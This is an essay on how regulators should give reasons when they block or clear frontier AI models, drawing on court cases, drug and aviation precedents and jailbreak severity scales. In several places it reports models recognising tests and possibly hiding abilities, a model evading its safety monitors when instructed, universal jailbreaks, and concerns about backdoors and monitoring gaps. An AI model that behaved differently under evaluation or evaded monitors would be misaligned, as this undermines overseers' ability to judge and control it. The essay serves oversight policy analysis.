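The case concerned a statute, but an agency could also defend a release decision using only public evidence. The developer could then respond to everything the judge relies on. This approach fails when the public evidence is too weak. An agency that couldn't mention an intercepted message, for example, might lose a case it should have won.

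It also tempts officials who acted because of the message to defend their decision with the hospital tests, which they had barely looked at. An American court that found this out could reject the public reason, as the Supreme Court did in the census case.

The Court of Justice was stricter in *Kadi II* (2013). Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had his assets frozen in Europe after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court found most of the reasons in the UN's summary specific enough for Kadi to answer, and he had answered them. He won because the European Commission had produced no evidence to support them. The court was willing to look at confidential material if the Commission had good grounds for keeping it from Kadi, but it would not accept a reason without evidence.

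The American court in *TikTok* required less evidence than the court in *Kadi II*. It deferred to the government's prediction about how China might use the app, even though China might not yet have used it that way. If Heron's developer challenged a forecast of hospital attacks, a court that followed *Kadi II* would want evidence for at least one of the agency's reasons.

### An outside expert reads everything

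Judges and barristers can rarely tell whether a test of an AI model was any good. An agency could instead let independent specialists read the whole file and publish their assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did something similar with Anthropic's secrets when it reviewed the company's risk reporting in autumn 2026.

In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right. But METR thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out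 of the public version. It couldn't describe them, but it could say that they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That remark is more useful than an ordinary redaction because METR told readers whether the hidden text would strengthen or weaken the argument, which they can't tell from a blacked-out passage.

In November, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it thought the details could speed up other developers, so readers got METR's conclusions without the best support for them. In a separate review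 that month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

METR's criticisms suggest that an expert can depend on a company for access and still disagree with it in public. But readers have to trust METR's judgement and can't check whether Anthropic's redactions were justified. An expert who reviewed the agency's file on Heron would be in a similar position. She might state publicly that Heron was clearly better than its competitors at attacking hospital software, that she was fairly confident of this, and that the testers had given it more help than a real attacker would have given. The developer could respond to all three statements. It could say more if the expert also interviewed its engineers before she published, which a special advocate could not do.

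### Published reasons with the secrets left out

Britain already publishes short reasons for a large class of security decisions. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block or unwind deals that give someone control of a company or of sensitive technology. When they make a final order, they must publish a notice that identifies the deal and summarises the order, its effect and the reasons for it. They may leave out material if publishing it would harm national security or, in some cases, commercial interests.

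The notices vary in how much they explain. In July 2022, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. Their published reason was essentially that someone might use the technology to build defence or technological capabilities that could threaten Britain. Readers can learn the kind of risk from this reason, but it would apply to many other technologies.

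Four months later, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company, to sell most of a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales. This time they gave two reasons. They said Nexperia might bring back work on compound semiconductors, an advanced kind of chip, in a way that undermined British capabilities, and that the factory's location might give the company access to expertise in the cluster of similar firms nearby. A company planning a deal could learn something about which factories would worry ministers, and Nexperia could dispute both points in public without seeing any intelligence.

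Neither notice contains evidence, so readers can judge whether a reason makes sense but not whether it is true. The Act also wouldn't let ministers stop a developer from releasing its own model, since nobody would be acquiring anything. But the system shows that a government can publish reasons routinely, even when it suspects a foreign state. In a notice about Heron, a government could explain that the model attacks hospital software in ways no competing model can, without revealing the prompt, the flaws or the intercepted message.

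### What the Pentagon told Anthropic

When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it stopped its own staff and contractors from using Claude but did not restrict other customers. The case is still the fullest American test of what officials must tell an AI company when they cite national security. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes how it began. On Friday 27 February, after Anthropic had refused to drop its last two limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to make the designation. "This decision is final," he wrote. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo of reasons dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day.

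Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its use in court in California. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Only the D.C. Circuit can review decisions under it, and the government may show classified parts of the record to the judges alone. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) summarises the main requirements of section 4713, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives the date the company received each document.

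| What section 4713 requires | What happened |
|---|---|
| Notice to the supplier before the decision, with the information behind it as far as security allows, and 30 days to reply | Hegseth claimed urgency, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March, after he had decided |
| In urgent cases, notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable afterwards | The department sent the written determination and supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June |
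| A written finding that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk | Hegseth signed one on 3 March, drawing largely on Michael's memo |
| A written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Anthropic argued that he had not reasonably considered any |

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change how it behaved, during a military operation. He also wrote that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He pointed out that Anthropic had become hostile in the press and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

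Once Anthropic had seen the memo, it had a strong answer to the main fear. The company can't access a Claude model after the Pentagon has installed it, the model doesn't change on its own, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government produced no evidence against any of this in the California case. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

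Judge Lin concluded that the department had acted on "a core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could easily have cleared up. This is good evidence that the government should give a company its reasons before deciding. A judge who read only the memo might well have believed it, because it came from a senior official and concerned a technical matter.

The department could have explained its decision without revealing secrets. It later filed the entire record in the California case on the court's public website, and Lin found no evidence that sensitive information had prevented it from giving notice. Michael could have emailed the memo to Amodei, since the two were still exchanging draft contract terms on 4 March, when Michael wrote that they were "very close". Even if some of the evidence had been classified, the department might still have been able to show it to Anthropic, which had passed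 an 18-month vetting process and held a Top Secret facility clearance for work on classified projects.

### How the two courts ruled

The courts reached opposite results on similar facts.

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | Section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an "adversary", not open insistence on contract terms | Section 4713 covers "any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
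| Notice after the decision | It violated due process, because the government showed no urgency | It was lawful, because the department had to move quickly and let Anthropic respond afterwards |
| Procedural errors | They mattered, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic later responded and Hegseth still refused |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth used boilerplate, and nothing showed that anyone had considered alternatives | He could choose a "clean break" over a detailed inquiry into every use of Claude |
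| Retaliation for speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Part of the disagreement comes from the statutes. The D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in section 3252. It also relied on a concern that Claude would refuse a task when the military needed it. Anthropic's technical answer did not remove that concern, because Anthropic trains restrictions into each new version of Claude and the Pentagon would need new versions, since it couldn't use a model "trapped in amber". Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at intentional, deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforced limits the government disliked.

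The courts also disagreed about the value of an early hearing, and Lin has the better argument. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's own terrorist-designation cases and on its August 2026 ruling for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court refused to presume there that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. Five weeks later, the majority held that Anthropic could not show it had lost anything, because it had "already mounted a failed challenge".

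But Anthropic brought that challenge to the same official who had told the public in February that his decision was final. Lerner and Tetlock's research suggests that people tend to defend positions they have committed to, so his refusal in June is weak evidence of what he would have done with the same facts in February. The majority's best reply is that Congress expressly allowed late notice in urgent cases, and that the department gave its reasons within about two weeks. That reply depends on the case having been urgent, but the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it is hard to see why it couldn't have waited a few days for an answer.

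Section 3252 also has a harsher secrecy rule, which bars federal courts from reviewing action taken "under such authority" if the government limits disclosure of a determination. The other techniques let somebody check the secret evidence, but this one excludes the judge, who is the main person able to do so. Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar, including reading it as shielding only the choice to withhold information from review, not the designation itself. The bar did not stop Lin from deciding the case.

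The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

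By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. On that date, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. If it doesn't, other agencies could cite the ruling. An agency that withdrew Heron could claim urgency, send its reasons two weeks later, reject the developer's reply and then argue in court that the reply would have failed anyway.

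## What should be explained when a model is cleared

American courts do little to make agencies explain why they cleared a model, because the people who could demand an explanation either don't want one or don't know they need one. A developer has no reason to challenge a decision in its favor. By contrast, Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in two courts because the government had excluded it. The people who will be harmed if the agency is wrong, such as patients at a hospital that criminals later attack, can't yet know that they will be. Drug regulators publish detailed explanations of their clearances, mostly because legislators ordered them to.

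### Why clearances rarely reach a court

Suppose the agency that blocked Heron clears Osprey, the rival model with a jailbreak of its own. Anyone challenging this in federal court must show a concrete injury that the decision caused and that the court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged FDA decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case because the doctors neither prescribed nor took the drug and their links to any harm were too speculative. The Court would not relax this rule just because nobody else might be able to sue. A hospital that feared an attack through Osprey would have similar trouble, since it would be harmed only if an unknown criminal acted. Heron's developer might have a better chance if it could show lost sales.

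Even if a challenger gets past this point, a court may treat the clearance as a failure to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs for lethal injections, a use the FDA had never approved. The FDA refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. It reasoned that an agency has to choose where to spend limited staff and money, and that it generally doesn't coerce anyone by doing nothing. But Congress can override the presumption by telling the agency when it must act.

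Ten years earlier, in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), the Court had found such an instruction in a law on union elections. Walter Bachowski lost an election in the steelworkers' union and complained to the labor secretary, who had to sue if he found probable cause to believe that someone had broken the election rules. The secretary investigated, declined to sue and gave almost no explanation. The Court held that he owed Bachowski a statement of reasons, including the essential facts behind his conclusion. It said that having to write one would make him cover the relevant points. Judges could ask whether the statement was rational, but they would not normally hold a trial on whether its facts were true.

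Whether a court could review a decision to clear a model would therefore depend largely on how Congress worded an AI statute. If Osprey needed a licence, granting one would be an agency action that a court could review, provided someone had standing. If developers could release models freely unless the agency stopped them, not stopping Osprey would look like the inaction in *Heckler*. A statute that said the agency "shall" stop any model it finds to add a serious risk would bring the case closer to *Dunlop*. Executive Order 14409 only sets up a voluntary arrangement, so it gives a challenger no comparable provision to rely on.

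### How drug regulators explain approvals

An agency must meet a publication deadline even when nobody can sue over its decision. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to publish its internal file, or "action package", after approving certain drugs. The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report on each medicine it evaluates for the EU.

| | What the regulator publishes | When | What it removes |
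|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval package | Staff reviews, a summary of conclusions and disagreements, the final decision memo, and the names of staff who took part and agreed to be named | Within 30 days of approval if the active ingredient is new, and otherwise within 30 days of a third request for the file. The summary is due within 48 hours unless it needs redaction | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information and other material exempt under FOIA |
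| FDA refusal letter | The faults that stopped the FDA from approving the drug | Promptly after the company receives the letter, under a policy the FDA announced in September 2025 | Trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details |
| EMA public assessment report | The scientific assessment, the reasons for the committee's opinion and a summary for the general public, for refusals as well as approvals | After the European Commission decides whether to authorise the medicine | Commercially confidential information and personal data |

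The requirement to record disagreements is probably the most useful part of the American rule. In June 2021, the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, although its outside advisers had voted heavily against it. The agency published its file within weeks, and readers could see that its own statisticians thought the trials had not shown that the drug worked. Doctors, hospitals and insurers could then weigh the approval for themselves. The EMA also publishes committee members' dissenting views.

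When only the company explains a regulator's decision, the public can miss most of what the regulator said. The FDA kept its refusal letters to drug companies confidential for decades. In 2015, its researchers compared 61 of them with the companies' own press releases and found that the releases matched only about 14% of the statements in the letters. In July 2025, the agency published more than 200 old letters about drugs it had later approved, and it began releasing letters about unapproved drugs that September.

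An AI regulator could not copy the drug timetable exactly. A drug remains the same substance for years, so a file published a month after approval is still useful. A month after a frontier model's release, its developer may have changed the safeguards and a competitor may have released a better model. The short summary, due within two days of a drug's approval, is a better precedent.

### What a badly documented clearance cost

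In March 2017, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane had a software function called MCAS that could push its nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change, but that key certification engineers did not. A panel of aviation authorities from several countries found that Boeing's certification documents scattered the details of MCAS among separate files and never presented it as one complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had tested it properly.

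Paperwork was only one of the causes. Boeing withheld information, assumed that pilots would react faster than they did, and did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. But an official who had to explain in a page why one sensor was enough would have needed to find out what the current version of MCAS could do, and might have discovered that the FAA's engineers were looking at an old one.

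The FAA also gave a kind of clearance after the first crash, when it told pilots how to respond to a fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. In December 2018, its staff estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The public learned of the estimate a year later, at a congressional hearing, after the second crash. If airlines and pilots' unions had seen it in December 2018, some airlines might have grounded their planes.

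The FAA handled the next clearance differently. Before it let the plane fly again in November 2020, it published the changes it would require, invited comments, answered them and issued a long summary of its review. By then U.S. airlines had been unable to use the plane for 20 months.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch in June 2026. Then two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had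 tested and approved the model.

Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026). About 20 companies had access when the preview opened on 26 June. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government explained how they had chosen the 20, and OpenAI did not name them (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, said the arrangement had no law, process or oversight.

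*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives OpenAI's own reasons for caution. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so it stayed below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI still favoured a phased release, because such thresholds can't capture every way people might combine a model with other tools. It objected to the government helping to choose the customers and did not want this to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. OpenAI went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

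That release came on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI. OpenAI said government leaders had given it a green light (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

The government published no findings. Outsiders don't know whether CAISI found a fault in the preview version, whether OpenAI fixed it, or which version the testers examined last. The version matters because even a sound review can describe a product that has since changed, as the 737 MAX shows. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable 5 nine days earlier, he had at least signed a letter.

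### Whether the White House approves anything

When Axios reported the clearance, a White House official denied that any had been given. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the ..." and that any testing was voluntary. This describes the law accurately, because Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing.

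It is hard to accept as a description of events. Ten days later, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. One source said it would do so through Gold Eagle, a new programme in which the government and companies find and fix software flaws. According to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, developers would need explicit government approval for each partner in future launches to selected partners. This affected both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak.

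The White House gave CNBC nearly the same denial. The two accounts conflict even if companies decide when to release a model and officials decide only who gets it first, because the official had said that companies also decide the scope of a release, which surely includes who can use it. The June evidence favours CNBC's sources. Altman described customer-by-customer approval to his staff, and Lutnick had attached a list of permitted users to his letter on Mythos 5. The evidence for a permanent system is weaker, because it rests on anonymous sources describing a plan.

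The denial also leaves a company that officials keep off a list with no decision to challenge. The company can't even be sure whether the government or the developer turned it down.

### Later models

No federal body appears to have published its reasons for letting any later frontier model go ahead. The best test case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on 3 September, at first only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "critical" level, which GPT-5.6 had stayed below. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

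OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is fairly candid about Astra. It reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. It doesn't mention a government review. Officials had restricted a weaker model in June because of its cyber abilities, so the public might reasonably ask what they thought of Astra. They may have tested it and found its safeguards good enough, they may have decided that a launch to businesses removed the worst risk, or they may not have finished examining it.

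CAISI could have answered, and it used to publish evaluations. In May 2026 it released one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). He supported the NSA's role in testing, but argued that open findings help other researchers and show how American models compare with Chinese ones. The centre, since renamed, was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That Associated Press story contrasted this with the government's public crash-test results for cars.

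Readers also can't work out the reasons from the framework, because only participating companies get its details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework, despite an agreement in the group's lawsuit.

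### Tested and found acceptable, or not objected to

"Cleared" can describe several quite different situations, and the public can infer much more from some than from others.

| What happened to Osprey | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|
| Officials tested it and found the risk acceptable under a stated standard | This version met that standard on that date |
| Officials tested it but reached no conclusion | Very little, unless they publish the results |
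| Officials had access to it and did not object | Nothing about the risk, because they may not have looked |
| The review did not cover it | Nothing at all |

GPT-5.6 belongs in the first row by OpenAI's account, though without the stated standard, and in the third by the White House's. Fable 5 showed in June how much this distinction can matter, because sources disagreed about whether officials had approved the model or just not objected to it before forcing it offline. Sources told Axios that the framework leaves out open models, so those belong in the last row. An open model's developer could truthfully say that the government had raised no concerns about it.

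American merger law addresses this problem by stating that the government's inaction does not prevent it from suing later. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may go ahead if it does nothing. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over the purchase in 2020. It lost, but its earlier inaction could not be taken as a finding that the deal was lawful. An AI agency that hasn't reached a conclusion about Osprey could give a similar warning in one sentence.

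### The case against explaining clearances

If the agency explains why it cleared Osprey, people may take this as a promise that Osprey is safe. Similarly, in a 2011 trial, the doctors Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin found that 39% of American adults thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs. Participants also chose between a new heartburn drug and an equally effective older one with a longer safety record. About a third chose the older drug, compared with about half of those who had first read that rare side effects can take years to appear. A statement of what the agency did not test could likewise make people more cautious about Osprey. Silence doesn't prevent false reassurance, because the headlines in July said that OpenAI had government approval.

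Officials may also fear that written reasons will expose the government to lawsuits if something goes wrong. American law mostly protects the government from such suits. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people in 1973, victims' families and the airline argued that the FAA's predecessor had certified the plane carelessly. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue over how the agency had chosen to check it. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a child who caught polio from a vaccine, the Court explained that the government can be liable if it licensed a product without first receiving test data that the rules required. A written explanation therefore poses little legal risk to an agency that followed its own rules, and the agency may need one to prove that it did.

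A developer has more at stake, because people harmed by Osprey could quote the agency's doubts against the developer in court, though the developer could quote the favourable findings in reply. Some firms would probably prefer a clearance without explanation, but the prospect of lawsuits is a reason for the agency to state its doubts accurately rather than hide them from the people who bear the risk.

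Reasons for a clearance could also help attackers if the agency lists weaknesses it decided to tolerate. That is a good argument for leaving out prompts and unpatched flaws, but a weak one for giving no explanation, since OpenAI had already disclosed that Sol could find browser bugs and that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. If a developer can safely publish conclusions at that level of detail, the government probably can too.

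Delay is a more serious objection. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it has lost staff. If its testers have to write a report on every model, they will test fewer models or take longer. The FDA avoids holding up drugs by publishing after it approves them, and an AI agency could do the same. It could also publish a full account only for models whose release it had restricted or on which its testers disagreed, and a few lines on the rest.

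A duty to explain clearances might still make officials too reluctant to grant them. An official who must sign her name to a clearance, but can hold a model back with an unrecorded phone call, will find the phone call safer. The FDA now publishes its refusals as well as its approvals, which suggests a solution. An AI agency would also have to publish its informal requests to delay a model, or officials would have another reason to prefer informal requests.

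## What a statement of reasons for a model decision should contain, and when

When an agency blocks or clears a model, its statement of reasons should cover the legal power it is using, what the model can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk the model adds, and what else the agency considered. The agency should also state its doubts and set a date for reviewing the decision. In an emergency, it can send a short version first and the rest within days.

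### The legal power and the threshold

The agency should begin with the law it is using, quote the test in that law and identify the fact that meets each part of it. Heron's imaginary statute covers a model that "adds a serious risk to critical infrastructure", so the agency has to explain why hospitals are critical infrastructure, why the risk is serious and why Heron adds to it. This step goes wrong when officials cite a power designed for one danger while worrying about another. Lutnick's June letter named foreign military intelligence, but Sacks, who gave the fullest defense of the letter, talked about a jailbreak.

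"Serious" also needs a more exact meaning. Developers have already tried to supply one through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks it describes contain capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one gets more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. An agency would do better to set and publish one threshold for everyone than to borrow the companies' own. Borrowing would save time, but a company can change its threshold and two companies may set different ones, so the agency might treat equally capable models differently. If the threshold has to stay secret, the agency can still state which ability it measured and whether the model barely reached the threshold or far exceeded it.

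### What the model can do

The developer can't check a claim like "Heron can attack hospital software" without knowing how the testers reached it. The agency should give the version they tested, the date, the tools and information they supplied, the number of attempts and what they counted as success. A score of 14 flaws out of 40 indicates greater ability if Heron had one attempt at each flaw than if it had a thousand.

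The agency should also name the ability precisely. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber tasks into four groups: prohibited, such as making ransomware; high-risk, such as writing exploits; low-risk, such as finding flaws that other models can also find; and benign, such as fixing simple or known flaws. Amazon's researchers had asked Fable to fix code, which falls in the benign group, but in one case they got code that demonstrated an exploit, which looks closer to the high-risk group. If the agency wrote only "cyber capability", it would leave out the distinction between fixing code and writing exploits, which mattered most in this case.

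Even careful testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability because they give it too little time, leave out a useful tool or write poor prompts. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that evaluations vary greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. A low score shows only the ability the testers managed to draw out, so an agency that clears a model should say how hard they tried. When an agency blocks a model, the bigger danger is uneven effort across models. If specialists spent three weeks on Heron and an afternoon on each competitor, they would probably find a gap between the models even if none existed.

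Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary ones and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by now an old model, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, or hide an ability. The agency should say whether its testers looked for this, for instance by making the tasks resemble ordinary work.

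High benchmark scores may exaggerate what people can do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, about half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, while the others could use the internet but no AI. Both groups worked on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Leading models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

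An agency could easily misuse this result. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The AI group got further at almost every intermediate step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, so they may have missed some of the available help.

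The models in the trial are also well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that an agency can't conclude from a benchmark score alone that novices could make a weapon, but only weak evidence that the models of late 2026 would give novices no help.

### How well the safeguards work

"People can jailbreak it" is a weak reason for blocking a model because it is true of every model. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a think tank's response to the June order, explains that a model learns only an approximate boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, so attackers can always find gaps. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works on many different requests. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, the institute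 also developed a jailbreak for that model within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days.

The agency should therefore say how much work the jailbreak took, how many kinds of request it unlocks and how often it succeeds. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once within 12 attempts on Gemini or 50 on Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account before the fiftieth. The agency should report results for a realistic number of attempts and say whether the developer's monitoring was switched on.

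### A severity scale from a company it would apply to

Officials and developers might argue less about a jailbreak if they measured its severity the same way. On the day the June order ended, Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It soon published an early draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (no real consequence) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

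| Criterion | Low score | High score | A rough reading of Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | None, by Anthropic's tests, because weaker models matched it |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack | Several flaws, but a narrow kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | A simple request, then several manual steps |
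| Discoverability | It takes specialist work, and the finder keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find | Probably easy to find, since people often ask models to fix code |

Assessors add up the four scores to get a level. They can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Amazon's technique would probably get that rating on Anthropic's own evidence. The rating may be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing two models over a jailbreak that it considers minor.

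The draft handles changing facts well because assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because scanners already detect it.

Adding up the scores is less convincing. If only one trusted researcher knows of a jailbreak and keeps it secret, the jailbreak scores nothing for discoverability. This lowers the total even if the jailbreak would help experts attack a power grid and a foreign intelligence service might find it next week. Officials could raise the level, but then their discretion would decide the case instead of the score. The scale also covers only cyber jailbreaks, so an agency couldn't use it for a biological risk.

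CNAS, which is outside the industry, had proposed four criteria a few days earlier. Three resemble Anthropic's, and the fourth is "depth", meaning whether the jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long autonomous task. An agency should add depth to Anthropic's list, because a model that will carry out a whole attack by itself is far more useful to a criminal than one that answers a single question.

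Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, later proposed a shared rating system for jailbreaks, in November. It is modeled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, and grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A shared scale is more useful than one company's, but the Forum's members still make the models whose jailbreaks it would grade.

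Developers look bad when they admit to a serious jailbreak, so they have a reason to underrate jailbreaks in their own models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks but object that developers grade their own models, often by rules they don't publish. They want independent experts to hear appeals and companies to publish how often they overrule those experts. An agency could use the scale in its statement if it did the scoring itself and gave the score for each criterion as well as the total. Outsiders also need to be able to check the agency's scores, because officials are biased toward blocking, which is often easier to defend than clearing a model.

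### Marginal risk

Capability gain measures what one jailbreak adds. The agency also has to estimate what the whole model adds, and that estimate can determine the outcome of the case. All figures in the following example are invented.

Officials think there is a 2% chance each month that someone will use Heron in an attack that costs $10 billion, which is an expected loss of $200 million a month. Blocking Heron costs its developer and users $100 million a month. That is less than the expected loss, but a block would not prevent all of that loss, because some of the attackers would succeed with another model instead.

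| | Other models would enable 90% of the attacks | Other models would enable 40% of the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected monthly loss | $200 million | $200 million |
| Loss that would happen anyway | $180 million | $80 million |
| Loss that the block averts | $20 million | $120 million |
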